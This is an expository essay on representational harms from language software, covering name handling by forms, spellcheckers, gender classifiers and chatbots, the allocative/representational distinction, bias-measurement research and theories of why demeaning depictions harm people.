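# Representational harms from language technology: erased identities, flattened naming customs and essentialist categories

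## Language systems, social categories and personal names

Representational harm arises when a system depicts a social group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Language software can cause this harm through the way it handles people's names. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that such harm follows when software erases identities and flattens naming customs, and that it includes reinforcing essentialist categories and power structures. Erasing an identity means leaving it out or making it impossible to record. Flattening a custom means treating its varied forms as if they were all alike. Essentialist categories are social categories that people take to be natural, sharply bounded and unchanging, and power structures are arrangements that give some groups more status and opportunity than others.

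Suppose a man named Miaoran Li registers to speak at a conference. The web form has boxes for a first name and then a last name, so Li, the family name that comes first in Chinese, ends up last. The spellchecker in his word processor underlines "Miaoran". To count the women among their speakers, the organisers run a gender classifier over the list. It gives Miaoran a 60% chance of being female, so he is counted as a woman. A chatbot then drafts his introduction from his name and talk title, and refers to him as "she".

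The case is invented but plausible. Gautam and colleagues use the name Miaoran and the 60% figure in a hypothetical of their own, and point out that many Chinese names are not associated with a gender when written in Latin letters. Real people report similar problems with forms and keyboards. TechSpot reports that some online forms reject the hyphen in Gandecha's name, and The Star's *I Am Not A Typo* (2024) reports that autocorrect changes Dhruti to "Dorito" and Rashmi to "Sashimi".

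### What the software does

A natural language processing (NLP) system is software that processes or produces human language, such as a spellchecker, translation program or chatbot. The fields in a web form determine what text these systems receive, though the form itself hardly counts as an NLP system because it only stores what people type.

A basic spellchecker marks any word that is missing from its list, so its results depend on who compiled the list and from what sources. Campaigners under the name I Am Not A Typo tested Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary on the names that parents in England and Wales gave to at least three babies in 2021. According to Cambrian News, the dictionary treated 5,492 of the 13,532 names, or 41%, as errors. How common a name was made little difference. The dictionary rejected Esmae, the name of 2,328 girls born between 2017 and 2021, but accepted Nigel,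 the name of 36 children born in the same years. The 41% figure predates changes by Microsoft, which has since added hundreds of names and improved the software's ability to detect likely names that are not on its list.

A classifier assigns each input a label from a fixed set. Most classifiers derive their rules from patterns in a collection of examples called training data. For a gender classifier that works on names, the training data may be a register of births that lists each person's name and sex. The simplest version counts how often each name belongs to each sex, so if 60 of the 100 people called Miaoran in the data are female, the output for Miaoran is 0.6. People often then choose to keep only the more likely label, in this case female. The classifier cannot return a label that its designers left out of the set, and its estimate describes the people in the training data, who may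 have little in common with the people being classified, such as speakers at a conference.

A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, divides text into these tokens. A common English name such as John is usually a single token, while a name that is rare in the text used to build the tokenizer may be split into several. To write a sentence, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

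The chatbot can call Li "she" without any step that sorts him into a gender, because the word is a probable continuation of the text so far. An organiser can at least find the classifier's label in the spreadsheet and correct it, but a reader may not notice the chatbot's guess because it is part of a fluent paragraph.

### What "gender" and "race" refer to in a dataset

A social category is a group into which members of a society sort one another, such as a gender, race, caste or religion. People made these categories and could have made them differently, but they are still real. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) describe race as a category that was shaped by political power and conquest and has material effects on people's lives. They therefore reject replacing racial categories in data with substitutes that an algorithm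 finds. They argue that race exists as a social fact, and that researchers who stop recording it can no longer measure its effects.

Recording race is harder than adding a column to a table, because what the column measures can change. Until the 1950s, US census interviewers decided what race a person was. From 1960, the census asked people to state their own race, so the figures under the same heading now measured self-identification instead of an interviewer's judgment.

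Gautam and colleagues list four aspects of a social category that researchers frequently conflate: identity, socialisation, expression and perception.

In a dataset, identity means self-identification, the answer a person gives when asked. The form of the question affects the answer. Hanna and colleagues distinguish open questions, which people answer in their own words, from checkboxes, which limit people to categories an institution chose in advance. A 1977 US government directive provided five such categories for race and ethnicity, and a 1997 revision allowed people to tick more than one.

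Socialisation is how upbringing and other people's treatment teach someone to behave as a member of a category. It can vary a good deal among people who identify with the same category. In *Toward Accounting for the Effects of Gender Socialization in Quantitative Research*, Hagen, Miratrix and Gajos (2025) repeated three tests on which earlier studies had found differences between men and women, and also gave participants seven items from a questionnaire about conformity to masculine norms. The questionnaire answers accounted statistically for more than half of the effect of gender in a test of reading mental states from people's eyes (248,256 participants) and a test of spatial working memory (7,730 participants). They added little to the explanation in a test of mentally rotating shapes.

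That is evidence that a gender column is often a proxy for something more specific, though it is weaker evidence about upbringing. The questionnaire measures people's current attitudes, and this kind of statistical analysis cannot show that those attitudes caused the scores. The relationship between the questionnaire and the scores was also different for non-binary participants, so the questionnaire cannot simply replace the gender column.

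Expression is how a person presents a gender or another identity to the world, through clothes, speech, pronouns and sometimes a chosen name. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), which examines how research on search and other information systems handles gender, distinguishes expression from identity, and also distinguishes what people mean to express from how others interpret it. The paper drops the distinction between identity and expression when it reviews existing papers, because their gender data come from too many different sources to maintain it.

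Perception is what other people take someone to be. Hanna and colleagues divide perceived race by the information available to the observer. Some observers have only a person's appearance, and data on their judgements suit studies of racial profiling in public places. Others have spoken or corresponded with the person and can draw on language, accent or surname, which makes their judgements more useful for studying discrimination in housing or at work. A person's own belief about how others see them is a separate variable and may not match what others would report. The observer may also be a machine. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines gender as the category each model attributes to a hypothetical writer from stereotypical cues in the writing, not as the gender of any real person.

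Li identifies as a man, but a stranger who reads his name in the conference programme may take him for a woman. Whether the data should record his identity or the stranger's impression depends on the question. A researcher counting how many women spoke needs Li's own answer, while one studying whether audiences avoid talks by women needs the stranger's impression, for which his name might be decent evidence. Gautam and colleagues criticise a study of NLP publications that used names both to establish who writes papers and to explain who gets cited.

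Often nobody knows which aspect of race a dataset records. The best-known dispute about fairness in algorithms concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica journalists used records from a Florida sheriff's office to compare the program's scores for Black and white defendants. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the county had determined each defendant's race, and he did not know. Race in police records may come from self-identification, other state records or an officer's quick look at the person.

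Text adds a complication because words have genders too. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) study the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person, such as a name and a later "she". They distinguish social expectations about people from the grammatical gender of nouns, the gender in the meaning of words like "mother", and the gender of pronouns that refer to a particular person. These do not always match. For example, many English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will imagine a woman, although no word in the sentence marks gender. Cao and Daumé also examined GAP, a test set of passages selected to contain two names of the same "gender", but could not tell what "gender" meant there or how the match had been established.

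*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) finds that relatively few NLP articles on gender bias go beyond a folk understanding of gender. Cao and Daumé describe that understanding as the belief that there are two genders, that people receive one at birth and keep it, and that language matches it perfectly.

### What a personal name does

A personal name distinguishes an individual from others and places that individual in a society. Communities weigh these two functions differently. Akinnaso's *Names and Naming Principles in Cross-Cultural Perspective* describes the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's comparison of two Pacific communities. On Truk, almost every person had a name that nobody else, living or dead, had borne. Among the Lakalai, fixed sequences of names showed where a person stood in a line of descent. Many names serve both functions to some degree. The Icelandic name Gunnarsdóttir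 helps identify a particular woman and also shows her sex and her father's name.

The power of a name to tell people apart is something one can calculate. Ramscar, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural structures of personal name systems reflect general communicative principles*, borrow the measure from information theory. If a proportion $p$ of a population bears a name, learning that someone bears it provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, and each bit halves the number of people it could be. In their example, 33% of people are called John and 1% are called Gerald. "John" then provides about 1.6 bits and leaves a third of the population as candidates. "Gerald" provides about 6.6 bits and leaves one person in a hundred. The average over everyone in the population is the entropy of the name system:

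$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the proportion who bear the $i$-th name.

Unique names would be best for telling people apart, but a large society would need millions of distinct, pronounceable words, more than anyone could learn. Ramscar and colleagues argue that cultures solve this by combining a small stock of shared names with other words, so that many people are called John but far fewer are called John Short. Some sharing of names is therefore useful regardless of any social meaning they carry.

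Names can mark membership of a group as well as identify a person, and these two functions can conflict. Sikhs commonly give males the name Singh and females the name Kaur. Because these names mark membership of a religious community, many people share them, which makes them a poor way to find one person in a filing system. CBC News' *Common Sikh Names Banned Under Canada's Immigration Policy* (2007) reported on Jaspal Singh, who had applied to join his pregnant wife in Calgary. A letter from the Canadian High Commission in New Delhi told his family that the names Kaur and Singh "do not qualify for the purpose of immigration", and his application stalled for more than a month. According to HeraldNet's *Canada drops Sikh name rule* (2007), the officials' reason was that the names were too common to process quickly.

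After the World Sikh Organization protested, the immigration department cancelled the policy within a day and blamed a poorly worded letter. The minister, Diane Finley, said the department would not reject any application for lacking an additional surname, CanWest News Service reported. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether there was ever a formal rule. Either way, the High Commission's letter treated the name as defective for following the Singh family's tradition.

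Software also uses names both to identify individuals and to assign them to groups. A conference database uses "Miaoran Li" to find one man's record. The gender classifier uses the name only as a sign of group membership, regardless of which Miaoran it belongs to. The general term for this second use is name-based inference, which means guessing a person's gender, race or another attribute from their name.

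### Two senses of "representation"

In the phrase "representational harm", "representation" has its everyday meaning of a depiction, here of a person or group, that other people can see, read or act on. This is easy to confuse with the technical sense in machine learning, which is usually an internal numerical encoding. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to receive similar lists.

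The confusion is a real risk because so much research on bias concerns embeddings. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveys 146 papers on "bias" in NLP, and embeddings are the most common subject, with 54 papers. It cites the well-known finding that the embeddings of names associated with African Americans lay closer to those of unpleasant words than the embeddings of names associated with European Americans did.

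That finding describes distances between lists of numbers, which users never see. It is relevant to representational harm if the distances affect an output, for instance if a program that rates the emotional tone of text scores a sentence as angrier when the name in it changes. Researchers have to test each system for this, since the effect of a skewed encoding on the output may be large in one program and very small in another.

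## How representational harms differ from allocative harms

Suppose an employer uses a program that rates the tone of cover letters, and the program rates a letter as angrier when the applicant's name is common among African Americans. If the employer rejects an applicant because of this rating, the applicant suffers an allocative harm, which is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity from members of a group. The program has also described the applicant as angry because of a name, which is a representational harm. Many people would call both harms "bias", but they need different evidence and different remedies. If the employer stopped using the ratings, they would no longer affect its hiring, but the program would still describe people with these names as angry.

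### Where the distinction comes from

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction in 2017. Later that year Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, presented it in her keynote "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS, a machine learning conference that drew nearly 8,000 researchers, according to WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. Crawford complained that most of the literature treated bias as a problem of allocation, such as who gets a mortgage, according to notes on the talk in Packt's *20 lessons on bias in machine learning systems*.

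According to Gizmodo (2017), Crawford defined allocative harm in terms of the opportunities and resources that a system grants or withholds, and gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women. Crawford said representational harm happens when a system helps keep some groups subordinate because of their identity, whether or not it withholds any resource. Google Photos, for example, labelled Black people as "gorillas". The label repeated an old slur that denies that Black people are human, even though it withheld nothing from the people in the photographs.

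Crawford also divided representational harm into five types. One is stereotyping, as when translation software picks "he" or "she" to match an occupation although the Turkish original has no gendered pronoun. Another is failure of recognition, as when camera software wrongly detected blinking in Asian faces. The other types are denigration, under-representation and "ex-nomination", which means leaving a dominant group unnamed so that it seems like the norm.

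The keynote described allocative harms as immediate, discrete, easily quantified and transactional, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse, difficult to formalise and cultural. *Bias I*, a chapter of an online guide to algorithmic bias, reproduces this comparison.

A refused mortgage is a clear example of an allocative harm. It happens on a particular day, in a transaction between a bank and a customer, and an investigator can examine it as a single decision. An auditor can also count how many women and men the bank refuses. If an image search for "CEO" returns almost nothing but men, any effect is on what people think of women and on their shared picture of who runs companies. That effect comes slowly, mixes with the effects of films, newspapers and real offices, and has no obvious unit of measurement.

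These pairs describe typical cases but make poor definitions. A representational harm can occur at a particular moment, as when Google Photos put its label on particular photographs, and an allocative harm can be long-lasting, since a family that a bank refuses may be poorer for decades. "Transactional" is probably the most useful of the words, because a transaction gives an injured person something definite to complain about. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. A rejected applicant can show a court an application and a rejection, but someone who has spent years looking at pictures of male executives has nothing similar to show.

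### Exact definitions, and a third kind of harm

Blodgett and colleagues say allocative harm (they write "allocational") arises when an automated system allocates resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, *unfairly* to different social groups. Crawford's wording omits unfairness, but withholding a resource cannot be the harm by itself, since every lender withholds money from somebody. An unequal allocation may be fair. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, imagine a model that offers flu shots to older adults before younger ones because older people are at greater risk.

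Crawford defines representational harm by a result in society, the reinforcement of a group's subordination, so an investigator would need evidence about society to establish it. Blodgett and colleagues later define it by how a system depicts a group or fails to recognise it, so one can often find the harm by reading the output. The later definition is much easier to apply, but someone still has to explain why the output harms anyone if it has no further effect.

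Quality-of-service harm arises when a system works worse for some groups than for others. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2023) cites research in which speech recognition software made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Because of such errors, users have to repeat themselves or change how they speak, and some lose the benefit of the service altogether.

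Researchers disagree about whether differences in performance are a representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues counted them as one, and Ghosh and Wilson describe a 2020 classification that does the same. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), which concerns AI in recruitment, lists them as a separate category, as do Shelby and colleagues. Keeping them separate seems better, because a man who has to repeat a command four times to a voice assistant has lost time, but nobody has depicted him or his group.

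Shelby and colleagues based their categories on a review of 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithmic systems. They recorded each description of a harm, grouped similar ones and regrouped them until they had five main kinds.

| Kind of harm | What happens | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system's inputs or outputs reflect unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; reifying essentialist categories |
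| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | Loss of opportunity; economic loss |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Alienation; increased labour; loss of a service or its benefits |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people or communities | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; violation of privacy |
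| Social system | A system increases inequality or destabilises society | Information, cultural, political and civic, socio-economic, and environmental harms |

Reifying a category means treating something people made as if it were a fact of nature. The erased identities and essentialist categories that concern Gautam and colleagues therefore both appear in the representational row.

The review is a good guide to what computing researchers have written about, but it is weak evidence that harms really come in these five kinds. The team included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among its search terms and deliberately kept those established names when grouping the results, which partly explains their prominence in the taxonomy. The team also took the wording of the six representational sub-types from an earlier taxonomy for software that tags images, so their origin is narrower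 than their position suggests.

### What research on bias has measured

In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues used the distinction to compare the harms researchers said they were worried about with the harms they measured. Of the 146 papers in their survey, 30 gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only 4 proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. By contrast, stereotyping, a representational harm, motivated 50 papers, and 58 proposed techniques for measuring or reducing it.

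One reason is that researchers often justified work on stereotypes by the harm stereotypes might cause later. About 16% of the papers named both an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocative one. When the immediate harm was stereotyping, the distant one was usually an effect on software that filters résumés. Many of these papers cited the later effect to justify their work even if they had not measured it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to do this, because other programs take embeddings as input.

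Even 4 is a generous count. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* that all four papers studied gender bias in programs that classify people by occupation, which is quite different from deciding whom to hire.

More recent surveys contain different counts, so it is hard to tell from them whether the pattern has changed. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published over ten years at four leading venues and found that 155 of them (82%) either left "bias" undefined or defined it only with a mathematical formula. Only three papers explicitly referred to the 2020 survey's recommendations when defining it. Ghosh and Wilson did not count how many papers measured each kind of harm.

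In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers, most from 2025, and classified them with the taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues. Representational harm appeared in 62 papers, quality-of-service harm in 36 and allocative harm in 24. Representational harm evidently still gets the most attention, at least on this topic. These are counts of papers that discuss each harm, so the 24 is not comparable with the 4 techniques that Blodgett and colleagues found.

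The change is clearer outside the surveys, where researchers now regularly give language models an allocation task and look at who benefits. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, lists eight such audits from 2024 and 2025 or slightly earlier, mostly about employment, but notes that established fairness benchmarks still tend to measure stereotyped or demeaning attitudes. Two of the audits found that models favoured historically marginalised groups, four found that models favoured advantaged groups, and two had mixed results. In Lukk's own tests of 14 models on requests for financial help, the models favoured ethnic minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked requests side by side.

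So allocative harm is not as easy to quantify as Crawford's list suggests. Cyberey and colleagues identify another difficulty, which is that auditors usually compare the scores a model gives, while people gain or lose by the decisions that follow. Suppose there are $k$ places, and let $\phi(A,k)$ be the proportion of group $A$'s candidates who get one. A common measure of the gap in outcomes between groups $A$ and $B$, called the demographic parity gap, is

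$$\Delta DP = \phi(A,k) - \phi(B,k)$$

Many audits report the difference between the groups' average scores instead of the difference between their success rates. This can mislead. If three women score 6, 6 and 0 and three men each score 4, both averages are 4, so the audit finds no bias. But if there are only two places, both go to women. Two thirds of the women and none of the men succeed, a gap of 2/3.

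Cyberey and colleagues simulated selections with ten language models to test how well the difference in average scores between groups tracks the demographic parity gap, which is the difference in their selection rates. The correlation was 0.89 when the models graded essays, but only 0.13, and not statistically significant, when they screened résumés. The résumé scores were heavily skewed and had more extreme outliers, which may explain the weaker correlation. Another measure, based on how often the model preferred each group's member across all pairs of candidates from different groups, correlated more strongly with the gap on both tasks, at 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays.

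### Four cases involving names

The clearest evidence that people can lose opportunities because of their names comes from an experiment on human employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a name that sounded either African American or white. Random assignment made the two sets of résumés equally good on average, so a difference in responses had to come from the names.

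Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from NBER, the economics research organisation that issued the working paper, applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get a callback, while applicants with African American names needed to send about 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more than those with African American names. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and sizes of employer, and there was little evidence that employers were using the names to guess social class.

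The result has held up, although the gap may be smaller now. Gao and colleagues cite a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, which found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 3.2 in the original. When they gave similar pairs of résumés to 14 language models, only the oldest, from 2023, favoured white names.

If ranking software moves a résumé down because of the name on it, the lost interview is an allocative harm, and this kind of experiment can detect it. The ranking might also do representational harm, because a recruiter who keeps seeing certain names near the bottom of the list may come to think that people with those names are poor candidates. To establish that, researchers would have to find out what recruiters believe before and after using the software, since callback rates alone would not be enough.

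In the next case, a bank lends money to Miaoran Li, the conference speaker from the earlier example, on time and at the standard rate. Its software also files him under "high-risk foreign surname", a label that the staff who handle his account can see. Li has suffered no allocative harm, but the label demeans him because of his name. An audit of approvals and interest rates would not detect this representational harm.

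Labels of this sort can affect later decisions. *Bias I* describes a case, reported by ProPublica, in which a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, sentenced a defendant to two years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Babler reduced the sentence to 18 months after the program's designer testified that COMPAS was not meant for sentencing. He said that without the score he would probably have given 18 months from the start. One man's sentence cannot show that the program treated groups unfairly, but it does show how a description in a file can add six months to a prison sentence. If another lender read Li's label and charged him more because of it, the label would also have caused an allocative harm, through a separate, later decision.

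A spellchecker that underlines "Dhruti" doesn't deny her money or a job, but it marks her name as a mistake, which looks like a representational harm. It also makes her spend time telling the software to ignore the error, which looks like a quality-of-service harm. Both descriptions assume that the burden falls unequally on social groups. The campaigners' figure of 41% does not establish this, because it covers all the names they tested, including Esmae, and people called Esmae are not a social group in the relevant sense. To show a harm to British people of Indian descent, for example, one would have to compare how often the dictionary rejected their names with how often it rejected other people's. A difference seems very likely, since any word list contains more of the names that were common in its compilers' sources.

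The last case combines all three harms. A student who has only one name applies for a scholarship through a web form that requires a surname. The form displays "Please enter a valid name" and does not let the student continue. The student spends an afternoon on the phone to the helpdesk and misses the deadline. The allocative harm is losing the chance at the scholarship, the harm from poor service is the wasted afternoon, and the representational harm is being told that a normal way of naming people is an error.

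Fixing one of these harms can leave the other in place. If the helpdesk tells the student to type "X" in the surname box, the application goes through and the allocative harm disappears, but the student now has a false surname on record. If the developers delete the message and let the form discard the application silently, the student loses the scholarship without seeing any insult. Something similar happened to Jaspal Singh in immigration paperwork. Canada's immigration department could allow his application to proceed, but its officials had already told his family that Singh did not "qualify" as a surname.

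### Is the distinction too porous or too narrow?

Several researchers describe the two harms as stages of one process. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) reports Crawford's argument that the biases behind representational harm are at the root of every allocative harm. According to *Position is Power* (2025), allocative harms arise when representational problems affect access to resources. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias". On this view, allocative harm is what representational harm becomes when money or jobs are involved, so it makes little sense to treat them as two kinds of harm.

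Representations can lead to unfair allocations, but allocations can also be unfair for other reasons. A form may reject hyphens because an old database cannot store them, even if the programmers had no opinion about people with hyphenated names. Outcomes can also be unequal when average scores are unbiased, as the example of the six candidates showed.

A defender of Crawford could answer that the programmers did have an idea of what a name looks like, and that this idea left some people out. This is a reasonable point about databases. But if every design assumption counts as a representation, then every allocation stems from a representation by definition, and the claim no longer helps explain what causes unfair decisions. Researchers would still need to test whether a particular stereotype in a particular system affects who gets a job, and the 2020 survey found that they mostly had not.

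The boundary is also uncertain because Shelby and colleagues count information as a resource that a system can withhold. A search engine that hides pages about a religious minority therefore both erases the minority and denies its members a resource. If respect also counted as a resource, all representational harm would be allocative. Their taxonomy lists alienation as a representational harm when a system fails to acknowledge that someone's group membership matters, and as a quality-of-service harm when a person feels shut out by a product that keeps failing. Someone whose phone "corrects" her name every day might struggle to say which she feels. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge "gray areas", and they found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed.

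Others object that the original pair covers too little. Invasions of privacy, online harassment and environmental damage do not fit well under either heading. Smith and colleagues also examined 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports about generative AI and Black communities. Harm to social systems appeared in 21 of them, compared with 12 for representational harm and 8 for allocative harm, partly because of recent coverage of the environmental effects of data centres. These gaps are a good reason not to use the two terms as a complete checklist, but they are a weak criticism of Crawford, who was trying to persuade researchers to look beyond allocation and did not need a full inventory for that.

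The overlap is less troubling if one uses the terms to classify effects rather than events, because one event can have both kinds of effect. Crawford's keynote included an example. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for first names common among Black people brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white people. The advertisements presented anyone who searched with an association between Black people and crime, which is a representational harm. Sweeney argued that people could also lose jobs if employers searched for applicants' names, which would be an allocative harm.

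These two effects require separate evidence. Counting advertisements is enough to establish the association, but only a study of employers could show that it changes whom they hire. The effects may also need separate remedies. A rule that stopped employers from searching for applicants online would protect the applicants' chances of a job, but neighbours, landlords and the applicants themselves would still see the advertisements.

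## What makes a representation harmful

Many researchers would call the link between Black people and crime in the advertisements Sweeney studied harmful in itself. To support that claim, they have to explain who the link makes worse off and how, since showing it on a screen doesn't take anything away from anyone.

### The argument in five steps

Gautam and colleagues give their explanation in a single sentence, which goes from erased identities and flattened naming customs to essentialist categories and power structures. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is roughly as follows:

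1. Language systems erase some identities and flatten the variation in naming customs.
2. By doing so, they present social categories as fixed and natural.
3. This presentation strengthens essentialist beliefs, or practices that treat the categories as fixed and natural.
4. Stronger essentialist beliefs and practices help keep social hierarchies in place.
5. Language systems therefore harm people even when they withhold no resource from anyone.

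A gender classifier that reads names and returns either "male" or "female" erases non-binary people because it has no label for them. Its output also makes it look as if there are only two genders and anyone can tell a person's gender from their name. An administrator who works with this output for years may come to think of gender that way, or may design the next form with two boxes simply because the existing data have two values. Non-binary people then have to keep explaining themselves to offices that never ask this of anyone else. The classifier has helped keep their standing lower than other people's, even though nobody has refused them a job or a loan.

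The administrator who copies the two boxes may have no opinion about gender, so the argument has to cover practices as well as beliefs. An office can treat a category as fixed for decades because changing the database is a nuisance.

These steps need different kinds of support. Anyone can check whether a classifier has a label for non-binary people, but it is a matter of interpretation whether its two labels present gender as natural, since a user might see them as a limitation of the software. The claims about beliefs, practices and hierarchies are causal, so they need evidence from psychology and the social sciences. The conclusion also depends on the moral assumption that keeping a hierarchy in place harms the people at the bottom of it. Few critics of these systems would dispute that assumption, but it means the harm can reach people who have never used the software.

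### What the cited source supports

Gautam and colleagues cite *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* by Chien and Danks (2024) for the claim about essentialist categories and power structures. That paper mentions both, but in a list of harms that other researchers had named. Chien and Danks searched two databases for the phrase "representational harms", followed the citations, and sorted the definitions they found into nine types. They cite seven earlier works for the use of essentialist categories and three for hierarchies and marginalisation. All the applications they list for essentialist categories are programs that caption, crop or tag images.

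They then criticise the definitions they have collected, partly because such definitions describe an association between a system's outputs and a social problem, with "the causation left implicit". A system that reflects an unequal society and one that makes it more unequal could produce identical outputs, and the definitions do not distinguish between them.

This objection applies directly to the claims that flattened presentations strengthen essentialism and that essentialism sustains hierarchies. So the source that Gautam and colleagues cite for the causal part of their argument says that nobody has spelled that part out. The argument may still be right, but it needs other support.

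Chien and Danks also object that most definitions are "behaviorist", meaning that they define harm in terms of visible behavior, such as using slurs or committing violence. This leaves out what happens between seeing an output and acting on it. A definition that assumes exposure to a stereotype leads to acceptance doesn't account for readers who reject it after thinking about it or because it conflicts with their own experience.

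A third objection is that a negative association is not always wrong. For example, a system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may accurately describe the current economy, and could help governments design better policies. Removing the association might even do damage, because lenders could approve loans for people without giving them the support they need to repay.

This is a good reason not to treat every unflattering output as a harm. It has less force against the argument about names, because those outputs are often false. A form that rejects people without surnames, for example, is built on the false assumption that everyone has one. Stereotypes about names are a harder case. Gautam and colleagues mention that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. If parents in that class did choose the name more often, a model that repeated the association would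 be accurate on average but could still be unfair to a particular Kevin.

### Three accounts of where the harm lies

Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harms as "harmful in their own right". They were responding to papers that justified studying stereotypes by citing their possible effects on résumé filters. The phrase could mean that a demeaning depiction is bad even if it has no effects, much as some people think it is bad to break a promise to someone who has since died. It could also mean only that the harm does not depend on someone losing a job or loan.

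Blodgett and colleagues' reasons fit the more modest meaning. They argue that representational harms matter because language helps maintain social hierarchies by labeling groups and passing on beliefs about them. For example, programs that detect toxic language rate tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. Blodgett and colleagues object that these ratings revive an old view of this variety as bad English, which people use to justify discrimination against its speakers. Reviving that view affects society even if no one loses a particular job as a result.

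Gautam and colleagues come closer to the stronger meaning. They list a failure to show "recognition respect" among the harms of misgendering, which means referring to someone as a gender they are not. Recognition respect is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the consideration people owe one another simply as people, which a speaker can fail to show even if the listener does not mind.

Chien and Danks define the harm as changes in people's beliefs, attention, intentions, judgements or emotions that may leave someone worse off. For example, a man might stop considering nursing as a career, or a student might become so afraid of confirming a stereotype that she avoids speaking in class. Changes can also occur within a group, as when its members become angry with someone who does not fit its norms. Chien and Danks treat discrimination and violence as symptoms that help to diagnose the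 harm, rather than as the harm itself.

To illustrate this, Chien and Danks asked ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars. It listed only men, starting with Messi, Ronaldo and Neymar. If harm lies in the depiction itself, the absence of women may be enough to make the list harmful. They instead ask how the list affects its readers, such as whether a girl who plays soccer now thinks she is less likely to succeed at it, or whether a boy starts to see soccer as a male sport. They did not study any readers, so the example shows what one would have to find out and is not evidence that the list harmed anybody.

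The third account comes from the philosophy of language. In lectures published in 1962, J. L. Austin argued that people do things by speaking, and distinguished several aspects of an utterance. Consider the sentence "Can you pass the salt?":

- The *locution* is the words themselves in their order.
- The *illocution* is what the speaker does in saying them. Here it is a request, although the sentence has the form of a question about the listener's abilities. It has an immediate consequence, called an illocutionary effect, which is that the speaker has now asked the listener to do something.
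- The *perlocution* is what happens in the world as a result. The listener may pass the salt, but may also pass the pepper or throw the salt across the room.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) apply speech act theory to language models. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutionary acts, things a system does in producing a sentence. The harm is the perlocutionary effect of these acts, which is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. They say this happens when the system generates the output, while changes in people's beliefs and feelings may happen then or later. Allocative harm fits the same scheme, except that the system *enacts* a hierarchy by distributing resources or opportunities according to it.

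A sentence entrenches a hierarchy only if it asserts that the hierarchy is right, offers a justification for it, encourages people to act on it, or redraws it. Denying that bisexual people exist redraws a hierarchy, and a classifier with no label for non-binary people does something similar. Corvi and colleagues give an example of a sentence that brings a hierarchy to mind without supporting it: "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles."

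Several steps of the argument hold by definition in this framework. Reification is an illocutionary effect that always accompanies stereotyping, demeaning and erasing, so an output that erases a group has also reified a category and entrenched a hierarchy. This lets a researcher identify the act by reading the text, but it assumes what Chien and Danks wanted someone to demonstrate. A hierarchy involves millions of people, and one sentence from a chatbot can hardly make a noticeable difference to it. Corvi and colleagues could reply that many small contributions add up. That is plausible, but somebody would have to estimate the size of those contributions, which can't be done by reading the sentences.

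Hanna Wallach, who helped distinguish allocative from representational harms, also co-wrote both the 2020 survey and the speech-act paper. The speech-act account is therefore best read as an attempt to make the earlier definition more precise, not as independent support for it.

### A misgendering that nobody reads

Suppose Robin, who is non-binary, registers for the same conference as Miaoran Li and enters "they" in the pronoun box. The chatbot drafts an introduction that calls Robin "he". The organisers then cancel the session and delete the file before anyone opens it. Did the draft do any harm?

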